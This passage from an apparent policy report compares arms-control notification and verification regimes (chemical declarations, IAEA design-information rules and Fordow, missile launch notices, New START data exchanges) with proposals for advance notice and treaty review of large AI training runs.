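The department therefore has 60 days to check and combine the forecasts, about a month for the annual records, and ten days for a late addition. Each company filing includes a certification form.

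The forecast gives the expected amount of each chemical and when the plant will make or use it, while the record gives the actual amount. Both state the purpose, such as sale to another manufacturer or export to a named country. For Schedule 1 facilities, the forecast is due earlier, at least 90 days before the year begins, according to the OPCW (2020).

The rule on late additions matters because business plans change. Under US federal regulations (*15 C.F.R. § 713.4*), a company must file again if, for example, it decides to use a plant it hadn't declared. In 2019, a notice on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reminded companies to compare their forecasts with their current plans.

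The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for AI reports lacked such a rule, although the department already used one for chemicals. The hypothetical developer decided on 15 January to launch a run on 1 March, too late to include it in the previous September's forecast. Under the chemical deadlines, the company would have had to report the run by 14 February, and the government would have had to tell the treaty body by 24 February. When the company decided in May to extend the run, it would have had five days to report the change before the 15 May deadline.

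Five days' notice leaves time to register a run but hardly enough to organise an inspection. The OPCW doesn't need to respond that quickly, because a declared plant may start work without its approval. If a plant exceeds ten times the declaration threshold, OPCW inspectors can visit it up to twice a year, with as little as 48 hours' notice. They examine the plant's records and take samples to check for undeclared chemicals. The forecast helps them choose a date when the plant should be running, and the later report gives them a total to compare with the plant's records.

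An undeclared plant won't be on the inspectors' list. Any member state can demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years. Paired declarations are therefore much better at exposing misuse of a declared plant than at finding a secret one.

The rules for Schedule 2 contain no automatic penalty for a late declaration, and the United States was late with its first ones. They were due 30 days after the convention took effect, but the government had accepted that deadline before it had the legal power to make companies meet it. Congress passed the implementing act only in October 1998, and the Commerce Department issued its regulations at the end of 1999. American companies' first declarations reached the OPCW in 2000, about three years late. Until then, OPCW inspectors couldn't make routine visits to American chemical companies,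 although they were already visiting companies elsewhere.

### When did Iran have to declare Fordow?

Nuclear safeguards show how much it matters which event sets a deadline. Iran's safeguards agreement requires it to give the IAEA design information about a new nuclear facility "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrives. Code 3.1, a clause in a supplementary document, turns this phrase into a definite deadline and has had two versions.

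The 1976 version normally required a report at least 180 days before the facility was due to receive nuclear material. The Carnegie Endowment (2009) explains that this left the agency too little time to prepare its inspections. In 1992, the agency's Board of Governors moved the deadline to when a state decides to build the facility or authorises its construction, whichever comes first.

Iran accepted the revised version in February 2003, shortly after the discovery of its secret enrichment plant at Natanz. In March 2007 it announced it would return to the old version. The agency replied that neither party could change the arrangement alone.

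On 21 September 2009, Iran informed the IAEA that it was building another enrichment plant, at Fordow, near Qom. Inspectors visited in October. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) reports that the plant was at an advanced stage of construction, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It had no centrifuges yet. Iran said it had brought in no nuclear material and planned to start operating the plant in 2011.

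Under the old rule, Iran's letter came more than nine months before the report was due, since the deadline would have been 5 July 2010 even if nuclear material had arrived on 1 January 2011. But Iran said that construction had started in the second half of 2007, which made the letter at least 20 months late under the revised rule. Iranian officials argued that the old version applied and that they had not yet needed to report the plant, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*.

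The date of Iran's decision also mattered because a decision in the second half of 2007 would have come after Iran stopped applying the revised code. If Iran decided to build the plant in 2006, however, it broke a rule that it still accepted at the time. Satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, and several governments told the agency that design work on the plant had begun in 2006. The images didn't show when Iran had decided what the site was for, so the agency asked for the original design documents and for access to the project manager.

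The IAEA concluded that Iran's silence was inconsistent with its obligations under the supplementary arrangements, but how serious this was remained open to argument. The IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) had addressed an earlier dispute over Code 3.1 six months before Iran disclosed Fordow. The adviser wrote that Iran couldn't abandon the revised code on its own, but that it was difficult to conclude that following the old version breached the safeguards agreement itself, because the agency had accepted that version for years. A finding of non-compliance also didn't oblige the Board to take any particular action.

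The Board rebuked Iran in November 2009. The following year, in Resolution 1929, the Security Council decided that Iran must apply the revised code without delay (UN Security Council, 2011). An AI treaty could avoid some of this argument by putting its filing deadlines in the main text, where a state couldn't dismiss them as an administrative detail.

An AI agreement would also have to choose between a deadline tied to the decision to train and one tied to the launch. Suppose inspectors visited a developer on 20 January and found 20,000 chips set aside, finished code and a schedule to start training on 1 March. If certificates were due four weeks before launch, the company would have until 1 February to file. Even in mid-February, it could claim that it had postponed the launch until April. If certificates were due as soon as managers approved a run, the company would already be in breach.

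But a company can easily deny having made a decision by calling its preparations a contingency plan. A better trigger might be the earliest of several events that leave records, such as a budget approval, a reservation of chips or a contract with a cloud company. The choice of trigger matters less for a training run than it did for Fordow, because only six weeks separated the developer's decision from the run's launch, while Fordow took years to build. The revised Code 3.1 is a closer model for declaring new data centres, which also take a long time to build. An authority that learned of a data centre at the planning stage could install meters before the first chips arrived.

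### Notice of missile launches

In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the expected impact area. According to the U.S. State Department's text of the *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*, it remains valid for four days, so a short delay doesn't require a second notice. For a submarine launch, the notice can name just a sea or a quarter of an ocean, which keeps the vessel's position secret. The agreement doesn't require a report after the launch.

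The agreement has worked well. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) found no reported disruptions since it began. Russia says it kept sending notices under the agreement after it stopped carrying out its main nuclear treaty with the United States in 2023. It gave notice in 2024 before firing its new Oreshnik missile at Ukraine. Most compliance records are confidential, so the evidence is partly that neither side has accused the other of breaking the agreement.

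Each side has its own strong reason to send the notice, because an unannounced launch might look like the start of a nuclear attack. In 1995, Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the message hadn't reached the radar crew. So notice also has to reach the people who will see the event.

In 2000, the two governments signed a more ambitious memorandum, which would have covered more kinds of missile and all space launches. Each side would also have sent a report within 48 hours after a launch, matched to the earlier notice. The system never began operating because of disputes over American missile defence and over funding and liability for a related data centre. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries have lasted, while broad and intrusive ones have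 often failed.

Simple rules don't guarantee compliance, though. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to give each other 72 hours' notice before a five-day period in which they plan to test a ballistic missile. Alberque and colleagues report that each has complained about missing notices. The agreement also allows several launches in the same period, so a state could hide an attack among announced tests. A training-run certificate would have a similar weakness if a company could use it for two runs, which is another reason to require a closing report.

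### Notice of nuclear tests

Underground nuclear tests needed much longer notice than missile launches. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited these tests to an explosive yield of 150 kilotons. Under its 1990 protocol, a state planning a test above 35 kilotons had to give 200 days' notice, so that the other side could send a team to the site. For tests above 50 kilotons, the team could measure the yield with its own equipment near the explosion.

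Seismographs in other countries could detect such a test without any notice, but they couldn't measure its yield precisely. The same explosion produces stronger or weaker seismic waves depending on the rock around it. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit, and many seismologists disputed the calculations. The treaty's original protocol was meant to prevent such arguments. It required each side to give the yield, time, depth and location of past tests so that the other could calibrate its instruments. In 1988, each side also measured an explosion at the other's test site.

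The 1990 protocol took effect that December, after the Soviet Union had conducted its last test, and the United States stopped testing in 1992. There is therefore almost no evidence of how the two governments would have handled a missed notice.

### Six-monthly reports under New START

The New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. It relied heavily on regular reports. Within 30 days after each six-month period, each side had to update its figures, including the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base. Each side also had to notify the other when a missile entered or left service.

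Inspectors could check these numbers on site up to ten times a year. The host declared how many warheads each missile at a base carried, and the inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads. Like a random audit of an attestation, each check covered only a small part of the declaration, but nobody knew in advance which part.

New START's verification system broke down in stages. Russia has not allowed American inspections since 2022, and on 28 February 2023 it stopped sending data and notifications. The United States stopped sending its own data in March and most notifications in June, according to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025). A government that stops reporting to a rival will probably lose the rival's reports too. Withholding reports in response is a simple sanction, but it leaves both sides less able to verify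 compliance.

The American assessment of Russia's warheads in 2024 shows how much information the reports had provided. The State Department was highly confident that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale, because satellites and other intelligence would have revealed that. But Russia was probably close to the limit and might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. American analysts no longer had the six-monthly figures as a declared baseline, and without inspections they couldn't count the warheads on individual missiles.

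An AI authority that relied on power readings and chip purchases would likewise struggle to rule out a run slightly above its limit.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. That month, Russian officials said their country would respect the treaty's limits as long as the United States did, while President Trump called for a new and better treaty instead of an extension (Congressional Research Service, *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*, 2026). In late September, the Kremlin complained that talks should already have begun (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). In November, Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, 2026).

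The launch notices have outlasted the six-monthly reports. This doesn't show that advance notice is generally more durable, because a launch notice discloses only a date and two places, while New START also opened military bases to a rival's inspectors. A certificate that listed only a training run's compute, location and dates would resemble a launch notice. If it also had to include training code and data, as in MIRI's draft, states might find it as hard to accept as the inspections.

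### Can anyone compare a training run with its notice?

Advance notice is most useful when outsiders can observe the activity, tell when it starts and compare what they see with the notice. All three are difficult with training runs.

| Activity | What outsiders can see | Start | Evidence to compare with the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launch | The engine's heat and the flight path | Launch | Time, launch area and impact area |
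| Underground nuclear test | Seismic waves | Explosion | Time, location and estimated yield |
| New enrichment plant | Construction, but not always its purpose | Decision to build, or first nuclear material | Satellite images, design documents and a visit |
| Schedule 2 chemical production | Little, if the plant also makes other products | Start of production | Plant records and samples |
| Training run | Power use at large sites, but not the type of job | First update to the model's parameters | Meters, logs and repeated segments of the run |

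An American satellite can detect a Russian launch whether or not Russia has announced it, so a missing notice is obvious within minutes. A missing certificate for an AI training run is much harder to spot, because power use alone doesn't show whether a busy cluster is training a model.

A launch also has an obvious start, whereas only someone with access to a developer's logs can check when a training run began. Following the 1988 agreement, a certificate could remain valid for, say, ten days after the planned start date, and the company would have to file again only if it missed that period. Otherwise, an authority might receive a string of amendments for ordinary delays, such as those caused by a failed network cable.

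Comparison also requires access, but nuclear tests offer a useful precedent. Seismologists could estimate the yield of an unknown explosion more accurately once they had readings from explosions of known yield. The power baselines that Scher and Thiergart suggest would work similarly. They would be less reliable, because a developer can alter its power use by changing its software more easily than a weapons laboratory can change the rock at its test site.

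Chemical production is the best match for AI training. A plant that can make several products may look the same from outside whatever it is making, as a data centre does, so the OPCW sends inspectors inside. But chemicals leave traces that inspectors can sample after production stops, whereas a company can move a covertly trained model elsewhere and delete the logs. Occasional visits would therefore reveal less at a data centre than at a chemical plant, unless tamper-proof meters or stored records showed what the chips had been doing between visits.

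Nuclear powers announce missile launches so that rivals don't mistake them for attacks. AI developers also lack this reason to give notice, and declaring a training run could reveal their plans to competitors. In this respect, too, developers are more like chemical companies, which file forecasts mainly because national law requires them to.

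## How would a company's pre-run filing become a treaty notification?

A company's certificate becomes a treaty notification when the national authority checks its figures and sends them to the treaty body as the state's own declaration. The treaty body may then share them with other states.

| Link | Passes on | Keeps back | Answers for an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company to national authority | Planned compute, chips, site, dates and purpose, plus code or a safety case if the law requires them | Business information unrelated to the run | The certifying officer and the company, in national courts |
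| National authority to treaty body | At least the compute, site and dates; under MIRI's draft, also the code and supervised access to the data | Anything the treaty doesn't ask for | The state, to the other members |
| Treaty body to other states | Anything from nothing to everything it holds, depending on the treaty | Whatever its confidentiality rules protect | The treaty body's director, to its governing council |

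Once the authority forwards a figure, the state is responsible for it too. A national court can fine the company or imprison the officer, but other states can complain only to the government. The authority therefore has reason to check a filing before sending it on. But it may be tempted to be lenient with a company that the government wants to succeed, so the treaty body should repeat at least the simplest checks.

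### A timetable for one run

Suppose a treaty requires both the national authority and the treaty body to approve runs above 10^25 FLOP. The company files 75 days before launch, the authority and then the treaty body have 30 days each, and the last 15 days are for questions. For the hypothetical run that starts on 1 March, the company would file on 16 December. The authority would send its declaration on 15 January, and the treaty body would finish on 14 February.

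The 15 days allow about three rounds of questions if states answer as quickly as Scher and colleagues propose. Under Article XI of their draft, a state must acknowledge a query about its compliance within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days.

| What happens | Earliest launch | Cost if 20,000 chips stand idle |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers finish on time | 1 March | None |
| The national authority takes 10 extra days | 1 March, with only 5 days for questions | None |
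| Either reviewer takes 30 extra days | 31 March | $42 million |
| Both take 30 extra days | 30 April | $85 million |
| The company raises its budget on 20 January and both reviews start again | 5 April | $50 million |

The costs use the late November rental price of $2.95 per chip-hour. Delays add up because each review has to wait for the one before it. In the original example, managers didn't approve the run until 15 January, so even without delays the company couldn't have launched before 31 March.

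The two reviews could instead run at the same time. If the authority forwarded the certificate on the day it arrived, the whole procedure would take 45 days, exactly the time between the managers' decision on 15 January and the launch on 1 March. But the state would then declare figures it hadn't yet checked, and the treaty body would see some plans that the national authority would have rejected.

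A change during training could cost more than one before launch. If the May extension had needed two successive 30-day reviews, the run couldn't have continued before 9 July. The chips would have been idle for 40 days, at a cost of about $57 million. The company could avoid this by asking in its original filing for permission to extend the run by up to 30 days. Its government and the treaty body would have to accept the same list of permitted changes. Otherwise, the company could have the treaty body's permission and still need to wait for its government's.

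### When the two levels disagree

If the national authority approves a run but the treaty body refuses it, the company has a valid national licence for a run that would put its state in breach of the treaty. The government might then have no legal power to stop the launch. National law should therefore make the licence conditional on the treaty body's consent. The reverse case is simpler because Article IV does not oblige a state to permit a run that the treaty body has approved.

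In the book's version, the treaty body's silence counts as approval. If silence at the other level also counted as approval, a run could start without anyone having read the filing. At least one of the two levels should have to give an explicit answer.

In the 2025 paper, even an explicit approval may not be final. Each member of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, can veto the treaty body's decisions. Article III sets no deadline for a veto, so one might come after a company has started training.

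A notification may never be sent if a country's filing threshold is higher than the treaty's. The hypothetical run of 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP is above the imagined treaty's threshold, but a country that set its own threshold at 10^26, as California did, wouldn't require the company to file. The country's authority would have nothing to forward, and the country would break the treaty without knowing it. A country with the same threshold as the treaty could make the same mistake if it left synthetic data out of its compute count.

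The threshold could also change during a review. Scher and colleagues would let the treaty body's director change the FLOP limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would last 30 days unless the Executive Council extended it. A run that was legal when the company filed could therefore be illegal by the launch date. To stay up to date, national law would have to refer to the treaty's current limit instead of stating its own number.

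Companies that operate in several countries may also have to report the same run several times. Belfield expects them to object to supplying slightly different information in a dozen ways. If a company reports one run to two governments and both forward it, the treaty body might register it as two runs, which would let someone pass off a covert run as the second one. A single form with one reference number for each run would solve both problems.

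### Military runs and runs in several countries

Article IV has no general exception for military training. It covers the state's own runs, so under the paper's version an American military laboratory would need a Chinese inspector's written approval to train a model with slightly more than 10^22 FLOP.

Article VII, on monitoring how owners use their chips, is more flexible. It allows more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. But the text doesn't explain how an inspector with less access would review the training code that Article IV requires. Scher and colleagues expect that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres. They also warn that different rules for different sites could make the treaty look unfair.

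A complete exemption would be worse, because a company could avoid the treaty by training under a defence contract. A defence ministry might instead file only a run's compute, site and dates. States could check these details without revealing the run's purpose by using the approach of Harack and colleagues, who assume that armed forces will use AI for secret work and that treaties may still have to cover it. They propose installing verification hardware in data centres and building a separate data centre that both sides have inspected. The separate centre would process sensitive records and reveal only the result of the check.

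A training run split across several countries could go unreported if each government counts only the work on its own territory. For example, if a company divides a run of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP equally among data centres in three countries, each site performs 8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below a threshold of 10^25, so none of the three governments would report the run. Such splitting could become common, and Harack and colleagues base their plans on the pessimistic assumption that it will reduce developers' efficiency only slightly.

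Under MIRI's draft, if a company in one country conducts banned research by hiring an employee in a second who remotely operates chips in a third, each of the three states is responsible for its part. Responsibility for declaring a training run could be divided similarly. The company's home state would declare the whole run, and each host state would declare the chips on its territory under the same reference number. The host's declaration would also cover a company from outside the treaty that rents chips in a member state.

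Some chips may be in a place that can't easily join the treaty. Taiwan, for example, isn't a party to the main nuclear treaty but accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

### A false certificate passed on in good faith

Suppose a developer certifies that a training run will use 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just below the threshold for MIRI's proposed ban, and secretly trains to 2 × 10^24. Its government believes the certificate and forwards it. The company officer who signed it has probably committed a crime, but it is less clear what the state has done wrong.

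Under Article II of the 2025 paper's draft, unauthorised AI development above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Other states could respond with sanctions against the state or, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military strikes on the chips. Such actions would have to be necessary and proportionate. The Executive Council may choose a milder response, such as extra monitoring, but the draft doesn't require it to consider whether the state was deceived.

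A treaty should distinguish a company's lie from a government's, because a government that expects to be punished for a company's lie has a reason to hide it. The treaty could treat a state leniently if its national authority had carried out the agreed checks, reported the error promptly and prosecuted those responsible. A state that forwarded an obviously implausible figure would have a weaker excuse.

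The deceived government would also have only five days to explain itself to another state, so it couldn't give the company the 14 days allowed in the earlier example of a power to demand answers. It would need a legal power to get answers, and preferably logs, within two or three days.

### Who may read the filing?

Under the version published with *If Anyone Builds It*, the treaty body keeps information about declared runs to itself unless it decides that a run violates the treaty. It must then give every member enough information to judge whether a violation occurred. Under the 2025 paper, by contrast, the treaty body must pass everything it receives or produces to the United States and China, without filtering it.

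Other members have no such right. The Executive Council may invite states of its choosing to its discussions and show them sensitive information. A French developer's plans could therefore reach Washington and Beijing, while the French government would have no right to see American or Chinese plans.

The rule applies only to information that the treaty body holds, which leaves some protection for trade secrets. Staff may review code and data at the training site, but inspectors may not remove data or storage devices. If they only read the code there, the treaty body would have no copy to pass on, though the inspectors would remember what they had read. The treaty body must take precautions to protect commercial secrets, but Article X offers a company no compensation if its secrets leak.

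Confidentiality makes the run register harder to use. Under either version, if Japan's intelligence service found a large run in another country, it would have to ask the treaty body whether the run was listed. A treaty could let any member submit a site and a date and receive a yes or no. The answer would reveal little about a declared run but would immediately expose an undeclared one.

The book's rule suits filings that contain code and data, since very few people need to see them. But it requires the United States and China each to trust an international organisation to judge the other's filings, and Scher and colleagues doubt that they would. If a certificate contained only a run's compute, site and dates, sharing it with every member would be less risky and would let more governments compare it with their own intelligence.

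### Chip registers and notice of transfers

The 2025 paper requires advance reports for training but periodic reports for chips. Under Article V, each state's first register of larger chip clusters is due within 120 days after the treaty takes effect, with updates every 90 days after that. The register includes serial numbers, where they exist, and details of how the chips are connected. Broken chips count as working until the treaty body certifies their destruction, so an owner can't hide chips by writing them off.

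A register could be almost three months out of date, so the draft also requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, even within a country. The treaty body must approve the move, and inspectors may watch it. In an emergency, the state may move the chips first and report as soon as it can.

These reports help officials check a pre-run certificate. If the hypothetical company certifies 20,000 chips at a site where the latest register lists 15,000, the other 5,000 must have arrived since then or be on their way. If no transfer notice matches them, either the certificate or the register is wrong.

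The draft relies on continuous monitoring at the sites for evidence of what the chips were doing, which may include operators' declarations of their workloads. It doesn't require a company officer to state every quarter that there were no other large runs. Such a statement would be easy to add, because a state could send it with the 90-day update.

### Belfield's international agency

Belfield would leave decisions about individual runs to national governments. His proposed International AI Agency would set common standards and check whether countries apply them. A company would seek any required approval from its own regulator alone, and the agency could later check whether a newly released model had been through that process. This avoids a second 30-day wait, but a lenient regulator could approve a dangerous run before the agency noticed a problem.

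As an additional check, auditors would receive continuing, anonymised reports on how operators used the chips in the largest data centres. One option is to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported run, but the auditor learns nothing about what it is computing. Auditors could match the anonymous reports to the register by site and date, and a busy cluster with no matching certificate would need an explanation.

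The agency would develop gradually from cooperation between government AI safety institutes. Belfield expects the institutes to want to share facts such as when a company plans to begin training. Inspections would come much later, as they did at the IAEA, which agreed on its inspection model about 13 years after its founding.

Belfield would give governments a strong reason to join by allowing exports of the most advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. But he thinks China would probably be left out because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to chip export controls and Western fears of espionage. Notifications under his plan might therefore never cover Chinese training runs, whereas MIRI's draft depends on Chinese participation from the start.

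### What could attestations supply on their own?

If companies filed only attestations, a government could still combine them into an annual declaration. It could list the large runs in its territory, their total compute and their sites, and state that it knew of no others. Other governments could compare the totals with the chip register.

| Treaty duty | Could attestations meet it? |
|---|---|
| Annual declaration of runs and total compute | Yes |
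| Statement that there were no other large runs | Yes, as far as the companies told the truth |
| Chip register every 90 days | Only if quarterly attestations also listed the chips |
| 14 days' notice of chip transfers | No |
| Report before a run starts | No |
| Inspectors' approval before a run starts | No |
| Order to pause a run | Only if the report arrived while training continued |

Sending attestations through governments lengthens the delay. Suppose companies attest a month after each quarter and governments then take 30 days to compile a declaration. The treaty body would first learn of the hypothetical run on 30 May, one day after its original end date. With annual attestations and two months for the government's work, it would learn of the run at the end of the following March, 13 months after launch.

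Scher and colleagues would use both kinds of report even in the early steps towards their treaty. In the second stage of a possible six-stage path, the United States and China would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, covering each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, but not its weights or algorithms. They would also notify each other before major training runs, though limits on training would come later. The aim at this stage would be to stop either government from mistaking rapid progress for preparations for an attack, much as launch notices do for missiles.

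### How far have governments got?

No international agreement in force appears to require notice of AI training. The closest step toward one is a set of talks between the United States and China.

In September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) commit them to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up the channel, but don't mention training runs or compute thresholds. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs.

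The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed to establish minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without going into its definition. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). At about the same time, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

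The incident channel matches one part of the second stage in Scher and colleagues' plan. Governments could use it to send notices of training, but they would first have to agree on a threshold and on what counts as a run. Their September statements used different names for the technology, "super intelligence" in the American one and AI in the Chinese one.
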